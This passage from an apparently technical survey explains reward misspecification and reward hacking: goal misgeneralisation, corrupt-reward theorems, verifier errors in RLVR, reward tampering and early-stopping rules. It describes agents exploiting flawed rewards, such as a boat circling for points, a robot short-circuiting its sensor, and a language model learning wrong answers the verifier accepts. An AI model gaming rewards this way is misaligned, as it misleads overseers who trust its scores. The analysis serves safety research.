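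On the training maps, a reward that heavily penalises lava and a reward that ignores it give every route the same score, so they produce the same behaviour and the same learning curve, step for step if the random choices are the same. The true reward would give the same curve too, if Alice's weights for the other terrain were right. This case is harder than the vacuum cleaner because Alice could measure the true reward throughout training and find nothing wrong, whereas measuring it would have revealed the vacuum cleaner's problem.

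Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and interpret it in light of the maps she had in mind. They call this *inverse reward design*. Suppose the reward of a route $\xi$ is $w^\top \phi(\xi)$, where $\phi$ counts features such as squares of grass and $w$ holds the weight of each feature. If Alice's true weights are $w^*$, the method assumes that she writes down weights $\tilde w$ with probability

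$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\kappa\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big).$$

Here $\tilde M$ is the training environment, the expectation is over the routes that a robot with weights $\tilde w$ would take there, and $\kappa$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Under this model, she is likely to choose weights that lead to good behaviour on the maps she considered. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to infer which true weights could have led her to choose $\tilde w$.

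Training included no lava, so Alice's choice is equally consistent with every possible weight on lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. It therefore samples many sets of weights that fit the evidence and plans a route that does well even under the worst of them. This route usually goes around the lava.

In the experiments, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square, so that the lava was hidden as well as new. The problem became much harder when the reward relied on a classifier that had only the classes dirt, grass and target, because it could label lava as the target. The method would also make a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as an unexpected pot of gold. And it requires knowing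 the environment for which Alice designed the reward, which a learning curve doesn't record.

### When the reward is right and the learned goal is wrong

An agent can fail much like the lava robot even if its reward has no error. CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of the level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The agents had learned to go right, which had earned as much in training as going for the coin.

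This failure, called *goal misgeneralisation*, occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. According to Langosco and colleagues, it requires training varied enough for the agent to learn real skills, and a substitute goal that correlates with the reward in training but not later. These conditions are weak, and most realistic tasks probably meet them.

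In another of their experiments, the agent had to open chests with keys and earned reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It had treated a means as an end, as in the example from Marklund and colleagues, but here collecting keys earned no reward.

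A little variety in training can help a lot. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading coins over the last 20 per cent of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Little of this would appear in the training return. The later paper *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) considers a training set in which a share $\alpha$ of the levels separates the true goal from the substitute. If returns range from 0 to 1, an agent that follows the substitute perfectly can lose at most 1 on each separating level and nothing on the others, so its average return is within $\alpha$ of the best possible. If one level in a hundred separates the goals,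 the agent's learning curve may settle only 0.01 too low, a gap that ordinary variation between runs could easily hide. The same agent can do very badly in use, where most levels may separate the goals.

In two of three maze games with a mouse, agents given ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels learned the wrong goal unless at least about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third game, about 1 per cent was enough.

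Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried an adversary that selects levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return, a shortfall called *regret*. Levels that separate the goals cause high regret for an agent with the wrong goal, so the adversary selects them more often. In the game where the cheese is usually in the corner, this worked when only 1 per cent of levels in the original mix separated the goals. But in a game with keys and chests, the most flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from past returns.

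The method also assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare levels, but this assumption fails in the lava example. A robot that drives through lava has zero regret under a reward that ignores lava, so the adversary would not favor maps with lava.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what agents pursue when training leaves the goal ambiguous. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some with a single goal and most with two goals in succession. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs. The agents' choices were systematic enough that a score for each object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs.

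Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training survived the second, even for features the second goal didn't have. The learning curve from the second stage plots only how well the agent reaches its new goal, so two agents could do equally well in that stage but head for different objects elsewhere because of their earlier training.

The CoinRun agent and the lava robot can both have faultless training curves and still fail in use. CoinRun's reward is correct, so the agent's score drops when the coin moves, and anyone still recording the score would notice. But the lava robot's score may stay high while it crosses the lava, because its reward doesn't penalize this.

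### When a missing factor does no harm

Some omissions do not change the ranking of policies. If bad weather lowers a delivery robot's true return by the same amount on every route, the designer can leave weather out of the reward. A factor can also be too small to change the ranking. If breakage on the short route had lowered the true return by less than 2, that route would still have been the better choice. Omitting a factor that never varied in training is also harmless if it stays constant in use.

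Abdel Sadek and colleagues give an exact test for whether a substitute goal is harmless in a single level. It is harmless if every policy that is optimal for the substitute is also optimal for the true goal. If only some are, the agent might settle on one of the others. For example, a maze with its cheese in the corner passes the test for the substitute goal of reaching the corner. The same test applies to a misspecified reward, but only once the agent has found an optimal policy, so it guarantees nothing about the policies the agent tries before then.

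Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimisation is also safe if the agent keeps every unrewarded attribute unchanged and the reward values the others correctly. Any gain in the specified reward is then an equal gain in the true one. Keeping the unrewarded attributes fixed can be very restrictive. In the recommendation example, the unrewarded attributes, diversity and well-being, use 98 of the 100 units at the start, and revenue and engagement use the other 2, so the agent could not improve anything.

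A weaker guarantee allows some trade-offs between attributes. Small improvements are safe if the reward covers the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of the shared resource and the agent wastes nothing. If the agent might be wasteful, it could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and only switching it off immediately is safe in the worst case.

The recommendation system meets the weaker condition at first. A unit of resource put into revenue initially adds seven times as much utility as a unit put into diversity. This advantage disappears when all four attributes reach 5, which is where the true reward peaks. The designers would need to change the reward or stop the agent at that point, where the specified reward is 10, but the learning curve continues up to 14.14.

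## Can the curve carry any information about the true reward?

Suppose the researchers who trained the CoastRunners boat had wanted it to collect points and had not cared whether it raced. The boat would have circled the same lagoon and produced an identical learning curve, but the reward would have been sound because points would have measured what the researchers wanted.

This example illustrates a general argument that a learning curve alone cannot reveal a misspecified reward. The argument is based on three premises, not on experimental results.

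1. The environment, the learning algorithm, the specified reward and the random seed (the number that sets off the program's random choices) fix the curve completely. Without the seed, the other three fix the probability of each possible curve.
2. The true reward is not one of these four. What designers want influences the reward they write, but training uses only what they wrote.
3. The observer holds the four fixed while comparing candidates for the true reward.

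Let $\theta$ stand for the four fixed things together, $L$ for the learning curve and $\dot R$ for the true reward. The first two premises give $P(L \mid \dot R, \theta) = P(L \mid \theta)$, so every candidate for the true reward makes the curve equally probable. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\dot R \mid L, \theta) = \frac{P(L \mid \dot R, \theta)}{P(L \mid \theta)}\, P(\dot R \mid \theta) = P(\dot R \mid \theta).$$

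The observer who started at 20 per cent therefore stays there. Statisticians call a model *nonidentified* when different values of an unknown quantity give the data the same probabilities. In *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, Poirier (1998) describes a drawback of using Bayes' rule on such models, which is that there are always some quantities whose prior and posterior are identical.

The specified reward can be strong evidence about the true one, as inverse reward design assumes. But an observer who has read the reward function and knows the rest of the setup learns nothing more about the true reward from the curve.

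The third premise needs more care, because someone who sees only a curve doesn't know the setup. Let $M$ be the event that the reward is misspecified. Then

$$P(M \mid L) = \sum_\theta P(M \mid \theta)\, P(\theta \mid L).$$

The curve can change the observer's beliefs about the setup, $P(\theta \mid L)$. For instance, a plateau just below 1 might suggest a game with a single prize. This changes her beliefs about the reward only if she already thinks some setups are more prone to misspecification than others. If she gives every setup a 20 per cent chance of misspecification, her overall estimate is 20 per cent whatever the curve looks like.

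### A world with the true rewards reversed

Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem that formalizes this reasoning. Their model, a *corrupt-reward Markov decision process*, includes the true reward $\dot R$ and the corruption function $C$ from their account of the boat. The agent sees the states it visits and the observed reward $\hat R(s)$ in each, but never $\dot R$ or $C$. It may know which class of worlds it could be in, but not which world in that class it is in.

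They judge a policy by its regret, which here means the true reward it loses over $t$ steps compared with the best policy chosen with full knowledge of the world. Their No Free Lunch theorem covers the class of worlds in which the true reward and the corruption can be any functions, with rewards evenly spaced from 0 to 1. In that class, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret of any policy.

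The proof pairs each world $\mu$ with a reversed world $\mu^-$. The reversed world has true rewards $\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s)$ and a corruption function $C_s^-(x) = C_s(1 - x)$, which undoes the reversal before the agent sees anything:

$$C_s^-\big(\dot R^-(s)\big) = C_s\big(1 - (1 - \dot R(s))\big) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

The agent therefore observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. Let $G$ be the total true reward its policy collects in $\mu$ over $t$ steps. In $\mu^-$ the same behaviour collects $t - G$, because at each step the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1.

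Let $G_{\max}$ and $G_{\min}$ be the largest and smallest totals that any policy can collect in $\mu$. The largest total in $\mu^-$ is then $t - G_{\min}$, which the worst policy in $\mu$ collects. The agent's regret is $G_{\max} - G$ in $\mu$ and $(t - G_{\min}) - (t - G) = G - G_{\min}$ in $\mu^-$. These add up to $G_{\max} - G_{\min}$, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Choosing the world $\mu$ with the largest $G_{\max} - G_{\min}$ completes the proof.

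For example, in a simplified boat race with two states, the boat receives a reward of 1 for each step in the lagoon and 0.2 for each step on the course. In the unaltered world, these are also the true rewards. In the reversed world, the true rewards are 0 for the lagoon and 0.8 for the course.

| Share of time in the lagoon | Specified reward per step | True reward, unaltered world | True reward, reversed world |
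|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Half | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that starts by dividing its time evenly and learns to stay in the lagoon has a curve that rises from 0.6 to 1. Its true reward either rises with the curve or falls from 0.4 to 0. If the agent kept dividing its time evenly, it would earn 0.4 less true reward per step than the best policy in each world. Any other division would fall further short in one of them.

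The theorem is about what an agent can achieve, but the pairing step also applies to an observer who only wants to know from a learning curve whether something is wrong. Every sequence of states, actions and observed rewards has the same probability in both worlds, so seeing even the complete sequence would not change the odds between them. A learning curve is an average of those observed rewards, so it cannot change the odds either.

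The theorem counts a world where the true reward is the exact opposite of the observed one as a possibility, however unlikely it is that anyone would write such a reward. Everitt and colleagues find the result unsurprising, since allowing every corruption function removes all connection between the observed and true rewards. An observer may put the reversed world at one in a million because of what she knows about designers, but the curve would not change her estimate. The ambiguity also arises without exact reversal. A short route that breaks something has the same curve as one that breaks nothing if the reward ignores the damage, which is quite an ordinary error.

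### More data from the same run

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a fuller record of training would carry no more information about the true reward than the learning curve does, even though the curve leaves out almost everything that happens. Their result covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a common way of training language models. An automatic checker, called a verifier, gives each response a reward of 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it doesn't. The verifier might compare a mathematical answer with a key, or run a program against tests. It can also accept wrong responses, such as a program that passes the tests but fails on other inputs.

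An observer who sees every prompt, response and verdict, together with the model's parameters and gradients, still cannot tell whether every accepted response is correct or some are errors. Two runs, one for each case, start from the same model with the same random choices. If their records agree up to some step, both runs select the same prompt, the model gives the same response, the verifier returns the same verdict and the algorithm makes the same update. The records therefore agree at the next step, and so on to the end of training.

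An alarm computed from this record therefore goes off as often when there are no accepted errors as when there are some. If it goes off in 30 per cent of faulty runs, it also goes off in 30 per cent of sound ones.

An observer who knows that some accepted responses are wrong still can't tell which ones, because for any division of the accepted responses into correct and incorrect, the opposite division fits the record equally well. A monitor that labels a given response therefore has at least a one-half chance of error under one of the two divisions. Nor can the training be reliably corrected without further information, since an update that makes errors rarer under one division makes correct responses rarer under the other. Moya and colleagues apply this argument to a standard precaution, penalties that keep a model close to its starting point. These penalties limit how far the model moves,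 but they can't guarantee that it moves away from errors.

In one experiment, a small language model was trained to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were right. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

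Anyone who knew the rules could have spotted these errors by reading a few responses in the record. This does not contradict the theorem, because the reader would be using knowledge of the task that the record doesn't contain. Moya and colleagues likewise rule out only a monitor that works for every possible notion of correctness, and they accept that knowing what the task requires can exclude some of those notions.

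### When the agent expects corruption

Everitt and colleagues tested whether an agent that expects some of its rewards to be wrong does better than one that takes them at face value, using a much easier class of worlds. Some states may be certified safe, and at most $q$ of the others, the risky states, are corrupt. The agent can travel between any two states and stay wherever it likes. High true rewards are common: at least half the risky states have a true reward of at least 1/2, at least nine-tenths have a true reward of at least 1/10, and so on.

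They considered two agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. One maximises expected observed reward, while the other treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximises expected true reward. If $q$ is at least 2 and there are $n$ risky states, some class of worlds meets all these conditions but makes both agents lose $1 - 1/n$ of true reward per step in the long run.

An environment might have ten risky states that show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, an agent that tries to maximise true reward settles on the state it believes is best, say the one showing 1. In one of the possible worlds, that state has a true reward of 0.1 and the state showing 0.1 has a true reward of 1. Only two states are corrupt, but the agent loses 0.9 per step forever and can never detect this from the rewards it receives.

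This result is also a worst case. An agent with an accurate prior does as well on average as its information allows. The argument also needs a prior that ends up favouring one state, although almost all priors do. The result rules out a guarantee that treating the reward as evidence will protect an agent that cannot check that evidence.

An agent can limit the damage without finding the error. A *quantilising* agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of always choosing the state with the highest. Everitt and colleagues prove that with a suitable threshold, and under the same easy conditions, its long-run regret per step is at most $1 - (1 - \sqrt{q/N})^2$, where at most $q$ of the $N$ states are corrupt. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this bound is about 0.06.

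Another experiment used a small grid with four goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and a corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. Over 100 runs of a million steps, Q-learning averaged 0.924 in observed reward and 0.009 in true reward. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged 0.915 and 0.765. The observed averages differ by less than 0.01, yet Q-learning, which had the higher one, earned almost no true reward. With only one goal tile, the quantilising agent's true reward fell to about 0.05, so its success depends on good states being much more common than corrupt ones.

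### Learning a state's reward from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while in that state. If the observed reward is inflated, observations from other states can't reveal the error. Everitt and colleagues therefore considered *decoupled feedback*, in which an agent in state $s$ receives a report $\hat R_s(s')$ on the reward of a randomly chosen state $s'$. The report may be blank if $s'$ cannot be judged from $s$. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case where every report about another state is blank.

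In one of their examples, a house robot finds it can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, and knows that at most one of the two places corrupts its reports. With ordinary feedback, the true rewards of kitchen and shower could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. Now suppose that in each place the robot receives reports about both places, and both sets of reports give 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. These values must be right, because any others would require both places to be corrupt.

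If the kitchen reports 0 for the shower and the shower reports 1 for itself, the robot knows that one of them is corrupt but not which. It could settle the matter if it knew the kitchen to be safe, or if it had a third place to ask. The general theorem has the same two remedies. The agent can learn the true reward of every state in finite expected time if each state meets at least one of these conditions:

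- The agent can observe its reward from a state known to be safe.
- The agent can observe its reward from more than $2q$ states, where at most $q$ states are corrupt, so that a majority vote gives the right answer.

The agent must also be able to reach every state from every other. Once it has learned the true reward, the agent can use that reward to plan, and its average regret per step goes to zero.

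The theorem guarantees that learning will finish, but not that it will finish soon. In the proof, the agent moves at random until it has received every report, which gives a bound of $4D|\mathcal A|^{2D}|\mathcal S|^3$ steps. Here $|\mathcal A|$ and $|\mathcal S|$ are the numbers of actions and states, and $D$ is the expected travel time between the two states furthest apart. With 25 states, four actions and a $D$ of 10, the bound is about $7 \times 10^{17}$ steps. An agent that explores more efficiently could finish much sooner.

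A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report. That holds for a short-circuited sensor, but a designer's mistake produces the same wrong report wherever the agent is. In CoastRunners, the agent could have requested the lagoon's score from any point on the course and received the same high number. Everitt and colleagues note that without limits on corruption, their impossibility result extends to decoupled feedback, because the agent cannot tell a world with no corrupt state from one where every state is corrupt in a consistent way. Decoupled feedback can help with a misspecified reward only if the reports come from a source that doesn't share the mistake, such as a person who evaluates the lagoon by watching a recording.

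*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar pair of results for language models. A detector that uses one score per response cannot reliably tell an honest score from an inflated one, because the inflated score could have the same distribution as an honest one. A second score for the same response can reveal the inflation. But if an attack raises both scores by the same amount, their difference doesn't change, and a test based on that difference does no better than chance.

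*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes a training method that uses the cancellation of a shared error. The agent asks for feedback on one action while taking another, which it picks separately. Suppose the honest feedback for two actions would be 3 and 5, and the agent has just done something that adds 100 to whatever feedback it receives. It then receives 103 or 105, depending on which action it asked about, so the difference is still 2. The paper proves that a form of Q-learning built this way eventually learns the correct differences between actions. The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. A supervisor who overrates one particular action would violate this assumption.

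Some assumptions about the errors make detection possible even with ordinary feedback. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) prove that an agent can solve the problem if the corruption is sufficiently "spiky", and they give an algorithm that finds the corrupt states. The algorithm worked in two simple grid environments. An observer could not run such a test on a learning curve, because the curve averages rewards across states.

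### When the premises fail

The independence argument depends on premises that often fail in practice. When they fail, the curve can be evidence about the true reward.

**People who know the true reward intervene in the run.** Someone who sees the boat circling might stop the run, change the reward or restart from an earlier point, and the curve would then break off or jump. The training procedure would include a person who reacts to the true reward, so the second premise would be false.

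*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) states exactly when the premise holds. It considers language models trained on random rewards while a checker records which answers are correct. Two runs with the same random draws but different checkers follow the same path if the checker does not affect the updates, the scheduling or the training's random choices. A team can therefore measure the true reward throughout a run without affecting the curve, as long as nobody acts on the measurements.

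A team can also intervene after training, when it decides which runs to keep. If it discards runs whose behaviour it dislikes, the remaining curves come from sound rewards more often than the full set did. But teams also end and discard runs because of crashes or budgets, and OpenAI published the boat run because its reward had failed. An observer therefore has to know how the team makes these decisions before drawing a conclusion from the fact that a run was cut short or kept. That knowledge is side information, and the curve only reflects a judgement that somebody made by looking at the agent's behaviour.

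**The specified reward contains measurements of the true one.** *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes verifiers by two error rates. A verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho^-$. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the average reward is

$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,p.$$

With $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, a curve at 0.66 means that 80 per cent of the answers are correct. An observer can calculate the true reward from the curve this way only if she knows both rates, because a verifier that accepts 66 per cent of wrong answers would also give 0.66 to a model that never answers correctly.

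The error rates also have to stay the same during training, and optimisation tends to change them. In the digit-replacement experiment by Moya and colleagues, about 97.2 of every 100 responses at the end of training were wrong but accepted, and only 0.6 were rejected. The verifier accepted every correct response, so the rejected responses were all wrong, and it was accepting over 99 per cent of wrong responses. This happened because the model had learned to produce wrong responses that the verifier accepts. An error rate measured on the model's early responses would have been very inaccurate by then.

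*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) studies a milder kind of corruption. At each step, the agent observes a reward from the true distribution with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and an arbitrary one otherwise. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, an average observed reward of 0.9 puts the average true reward between about 0.89 and 0.95.

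In both models the specified reward is built from the true one, so a different true reward would have produced a different curve. The observer can learn about the true reward from the curve only because she knows how the two rewards are connected, and she cannot learn that connection from the curve.

**The observer has beliefs about how hard the honest task is.** Suppose an observer thinks that no agent could learn to race well in fewer than a million steps, and she sees a curve that levels off near its maximum after ten thousand. She will reasonably suspect a shortcut, because the early plateau shows that the specified reward is easy to earn, and she believes that a reward for good racing would not be. This is the case in which $P(M \mid \theta)$ differs between setups.

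An early plateau that worries one researcher would reassure a colleague who believes that faulty rewards usually give agents too little to learn from. Both have read the curve correctly, so they would need evidence about racing and about designers to settle their disagreement.

Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that in some models a suitable prior makes a quantity identifiable in the Bayesian sense even though the data alone cannot identify it. The conclusion then depends on the prior, so the observer needs good reasons for choosing that prior.

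A general preference for simple explanations may not be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the related problem of inferring what people want from their behavior when they do not always act rationally. They found that an observer with a reasonable preference for simplicity still cannot distinguish the true explanation from others that would lead to very bad decisions. They conclude that the observer must add assumptions about what people value, which cannot come from observation alone. For the boat, one such assumption would be that people who enter a race want to finish it.

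## When does a rise in the specified reward guarantee a rise in the true one?

A rising learning curve would be reassuring if the true reward could never fall while the specified reward rose. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out which pairs of rewards have this property and found that very few do.

They call a pair of rewards *hackable* if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. With returns $J_1$ and $J_2$, this means that the agent has two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ available such that

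$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If no such policies exist, the pair is *unhackable*. Even then, a rise in the specified reward guarantees only that the true reward does not fall, because the definition allows ties. A pair is unhackable for uninteresting reasons if the two rewards are *equivalent*, meaning they rank all the policies in the same way, or if either reward is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same return.

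Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans some or all of three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1, so the true reward is the number of rooms cleaned. Suppose the specified reward counts only the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its specified reward rises from 0 to 1 but its true reward falls from 2 to 1, so the pair is hackable. Now suppose the specified reward is 1 for each of the attic and the bedroom. If the robot cleans the same rooms every day, the pair is unhackable, because switching to a set of rooms with a higher specified reward never lowers the true reward.

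The guarantee disappears if the robot can vary its choice at random. Suppose it cleans the attic and kitchen every day and the bedroom one day in ten. It averages 1.1 in specified reward and 2.1 in true reward. If it switches to cleaning only the attic and bedroom every day, both averages become 2, so the specified reward rises and the true reward falls.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the same contrast holds in every finite environment:

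- Over all policies that may choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two are equivalent or one of them is trivial.
- Over any finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it.

Restricting the agent to random policies that are nearly optimal for the specified reward does not help, and neither does restricting it to nearly deterministic policies. However, a finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, and the same is true of the policies available to a Q-learning agent that takes the best-looking action except for a fixed rate of random exploration. A safe and non-trivial specified reward therefore exists for such an agent, but a designer would need to know a lot about the true reward to find it.

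### Rewards as directions

Random policies make safe pairs rare because return is linear in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Let $\eta_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to treat each policy as a point in a space with one axis for every state-action pair. The possible policies fill a flat-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies along that direction.

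A simplified boat game illustrates this. Let $x$ be the number of checkpoints the boat passes in a race and $y$ the number of targets it hits. The boat can idle, which gives $(0,0)$, race hard, which gives $(5,1)$, or make detours for targets, which gives $(3,5)$. By choosing among these at random before each race, it can achieve any average $(x,y)$ in the triangle formed by these three points. The designers care only about checkpoints, so the true reward is $x$. The game awards a point for each checkpoint and each target, so the specified reward is $x+y$.

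In the triangle, policies with the same true return lie on a vertical line, and policies with the same specified return lie on a diagonal one. Because these lines cross, moving up and slightly to the left from any policy inside the triangle raises the specified return and lowers the true one. No such move exists if the two rewards point in the same direction, which makes them equivalent, or if one of them is trivial and has no direction. The lines also cross in every smaller region, so considering only nearly optimal policies does not rule out such moves.

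Among small random moves that raise the specified reward, the share that lower the true reward equals the angle between the two rewards divided by 180°. Here the angle is 45°, so a quarter of these moves lower the true reward.

If the boat can choose only among its three fixed policies, it cannot change its policy gradually. The true reward ranks racing first with 5, detours second with 3 and idling last with 0. Skalse and colleagues find an unhackable specified reward by gradually changing the true reward until two policies are about to swap ranks. In the boat game, this can be done by increasing $t$ from zero in the reward $x + ty$. Detours overtake racing when $t$ passes 1/2. At exactly 1/2 both earn 5.5, so the reward ties them without reversing any ranking and is unhackable over the three policies. It becomes hackable once the boat can mix policies. Switching from racing four times in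 five and idling otherwise to always making detours raises the specified reward from 4.4 to 5.5 but lowers the true reward from 4 to 3.

### What happens during training

Even if a harmful policy change is possible, training may never make it. Karwowski and colleagues therefore model training as *steepest ascent*, in which the policy always moves in the direction that raises the specified reward fastest. They expect most training algorithms to follow a roughly similar path.

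From the idle policy, steepest ascent increases $x$ and $y$ equally, moving the boat's policy along the diagonal until it meets the far side of the triangle, the line $2x + y = 11$, at about (3.67, 3.67). The policy can go no further in that direction, so it moves along this side towards (3,5), where the specified reward is highest.

| Policy $(x, y)$ | Specified reward, $x+y$ | True reward if only checkpoints matter, $x$ | True reward if only targets matter, $y$ |
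|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| (3.67, 3.67) | 7.33 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| (3, 5) | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The specified reward rises throughout training, but the designers' true reward climbs to 3.67 and then falls to 3. It would have been 5 if the boat had learned to race hard. The last column shows the true reward for designers who care only about targets, which keeps rising. Both groups would see the same learning curve, as the independence argument implies, and both true rewards are at 45° to the specified one. So even an observer who knew the exact angle could not tell from the curve whether the end of training had lowered the true reward.

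Larger environments have many sides, and each one the path meets can turn it in a direction that lowers the true reward. The specified reward gained per unit of distance also shrinks along the path, so later moves point further from the direction of the specified reward and are more likely to lower the true one. If the angle between the two rewards is small enough, the true reward may never fall. If targets earned only 0.3 points each, for example, the angle would be about 17°. The path would meet the far side at about (4.78, 1.43) and follow it the other way, to (5, 1), with both rewards rising throughout. This pair is still hackable, because the boat could switch from a mixture of racing and idling to making detours, but steepest ascent from the idle policy never makes that switch.

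Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the true reward rises and then falls in small artificial environments, including grids, random networks of states and branching trees. They drew pairs of rewards at random and blended them into specified rewards at various distances from the true one. The true reward fell after its peak in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. People do not write rewards at random, so this figure is a poor guide to how often designed rewards produce such a fall. The experiments also varied how strongly each policy was optimised, instead of following one agent through training, so the plots are not learning curves.

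### When to stop

The true reward peaks where the boat meets the side of the triangle, so its designers would do best to stop training there. Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for finding such a point without observing the true reward. It requires an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between the two rewards. If training produces policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots$, one stops at the first $\pi_i$ for which

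$$\frac{J_{\text{spec}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{spec}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta_{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{spec}} \rVert .$$

The left side is the specified reward gained per unit of distance between the policies. The right side is the length of the specified reward after removing any part that doesn't affect how policies compare.

A move at an angle $\varphi$ to the specified reward gains $\lVert R_{\text{spec}}\rVert \cos\varphi$ of that reward per unit of distance. If $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90°, or equivalently $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$, the move lowers some true reward within an angle $\theta$ of the specified one.

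In the boat game, the specified reward has length 1.41, so a bound of 45° gives a threshold of 1. The boat gains 1.41 per unit of distance along the diagonal but only 0.45 along the side, which is below the threshold. The rule therefore stops the boat at (3.67, 3.67), just before the true reward would fall.

If the bound is correct, the rule guarantees that the true reward does not fall during training. If the gain per unit of distance also shrinks steadily, as it does in steepest ascent, the chosen policy has the highest worst-case true reward of any on the path. Without that steady decline, the rule may stop at a worse point, but it still prevents the true reward from falling.

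If the bound is too small, the rule can fail completely. Someone who believed the angle in the boat game was at most 18° would use a threshold of about 0.44. The gain along the side is just above this, so training would continue to (3,5). Karwowski and colleagues warn that in the worst case a wrong bound gives no protection.

The learning curve does not show the angle, because a different true reward would change the angle but leave the curve the same. A curve plotted against training steps also does not show how far apart successive policies are, which the left side of the rule requires. Flattening alone is not a reliable reason to stop, since a curve can flatten because the policy is changing more slowly, because it has met a side, or both. Even a confirmed change of direction calls for stopping only if the angle is large enough.

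Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, or from the method and amount of data used to learn the specified reward. Any large environment also requires estimating the visit counts, which may be resource-intensive and imprecise.

They tested the rule on the same artificial environments, where they had generated both rewards and so could calculate the angle. The true reward did not fall after its peak in any run. However, stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment, with smaller losses at small angles. In the boat game, for example, designers who care only about targets also have an angle of 45°, so they would stop at 3.67 and miss the rise to 5. The rule is worth using when a fall in the true reward would be much worse than a missed improvement.

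### Correlation on familiar behaviour

Designers may find it easier to judge how well two rewards agree on familiar behaviour than to bound the angle between them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the idea that people choose a reward because it tracks what they want in the behaviour they have in mind, and represents that behaviour by a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. A specified reward is *$r$-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ across the states and actions that the base policy visits. The two rewards can differ by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches.

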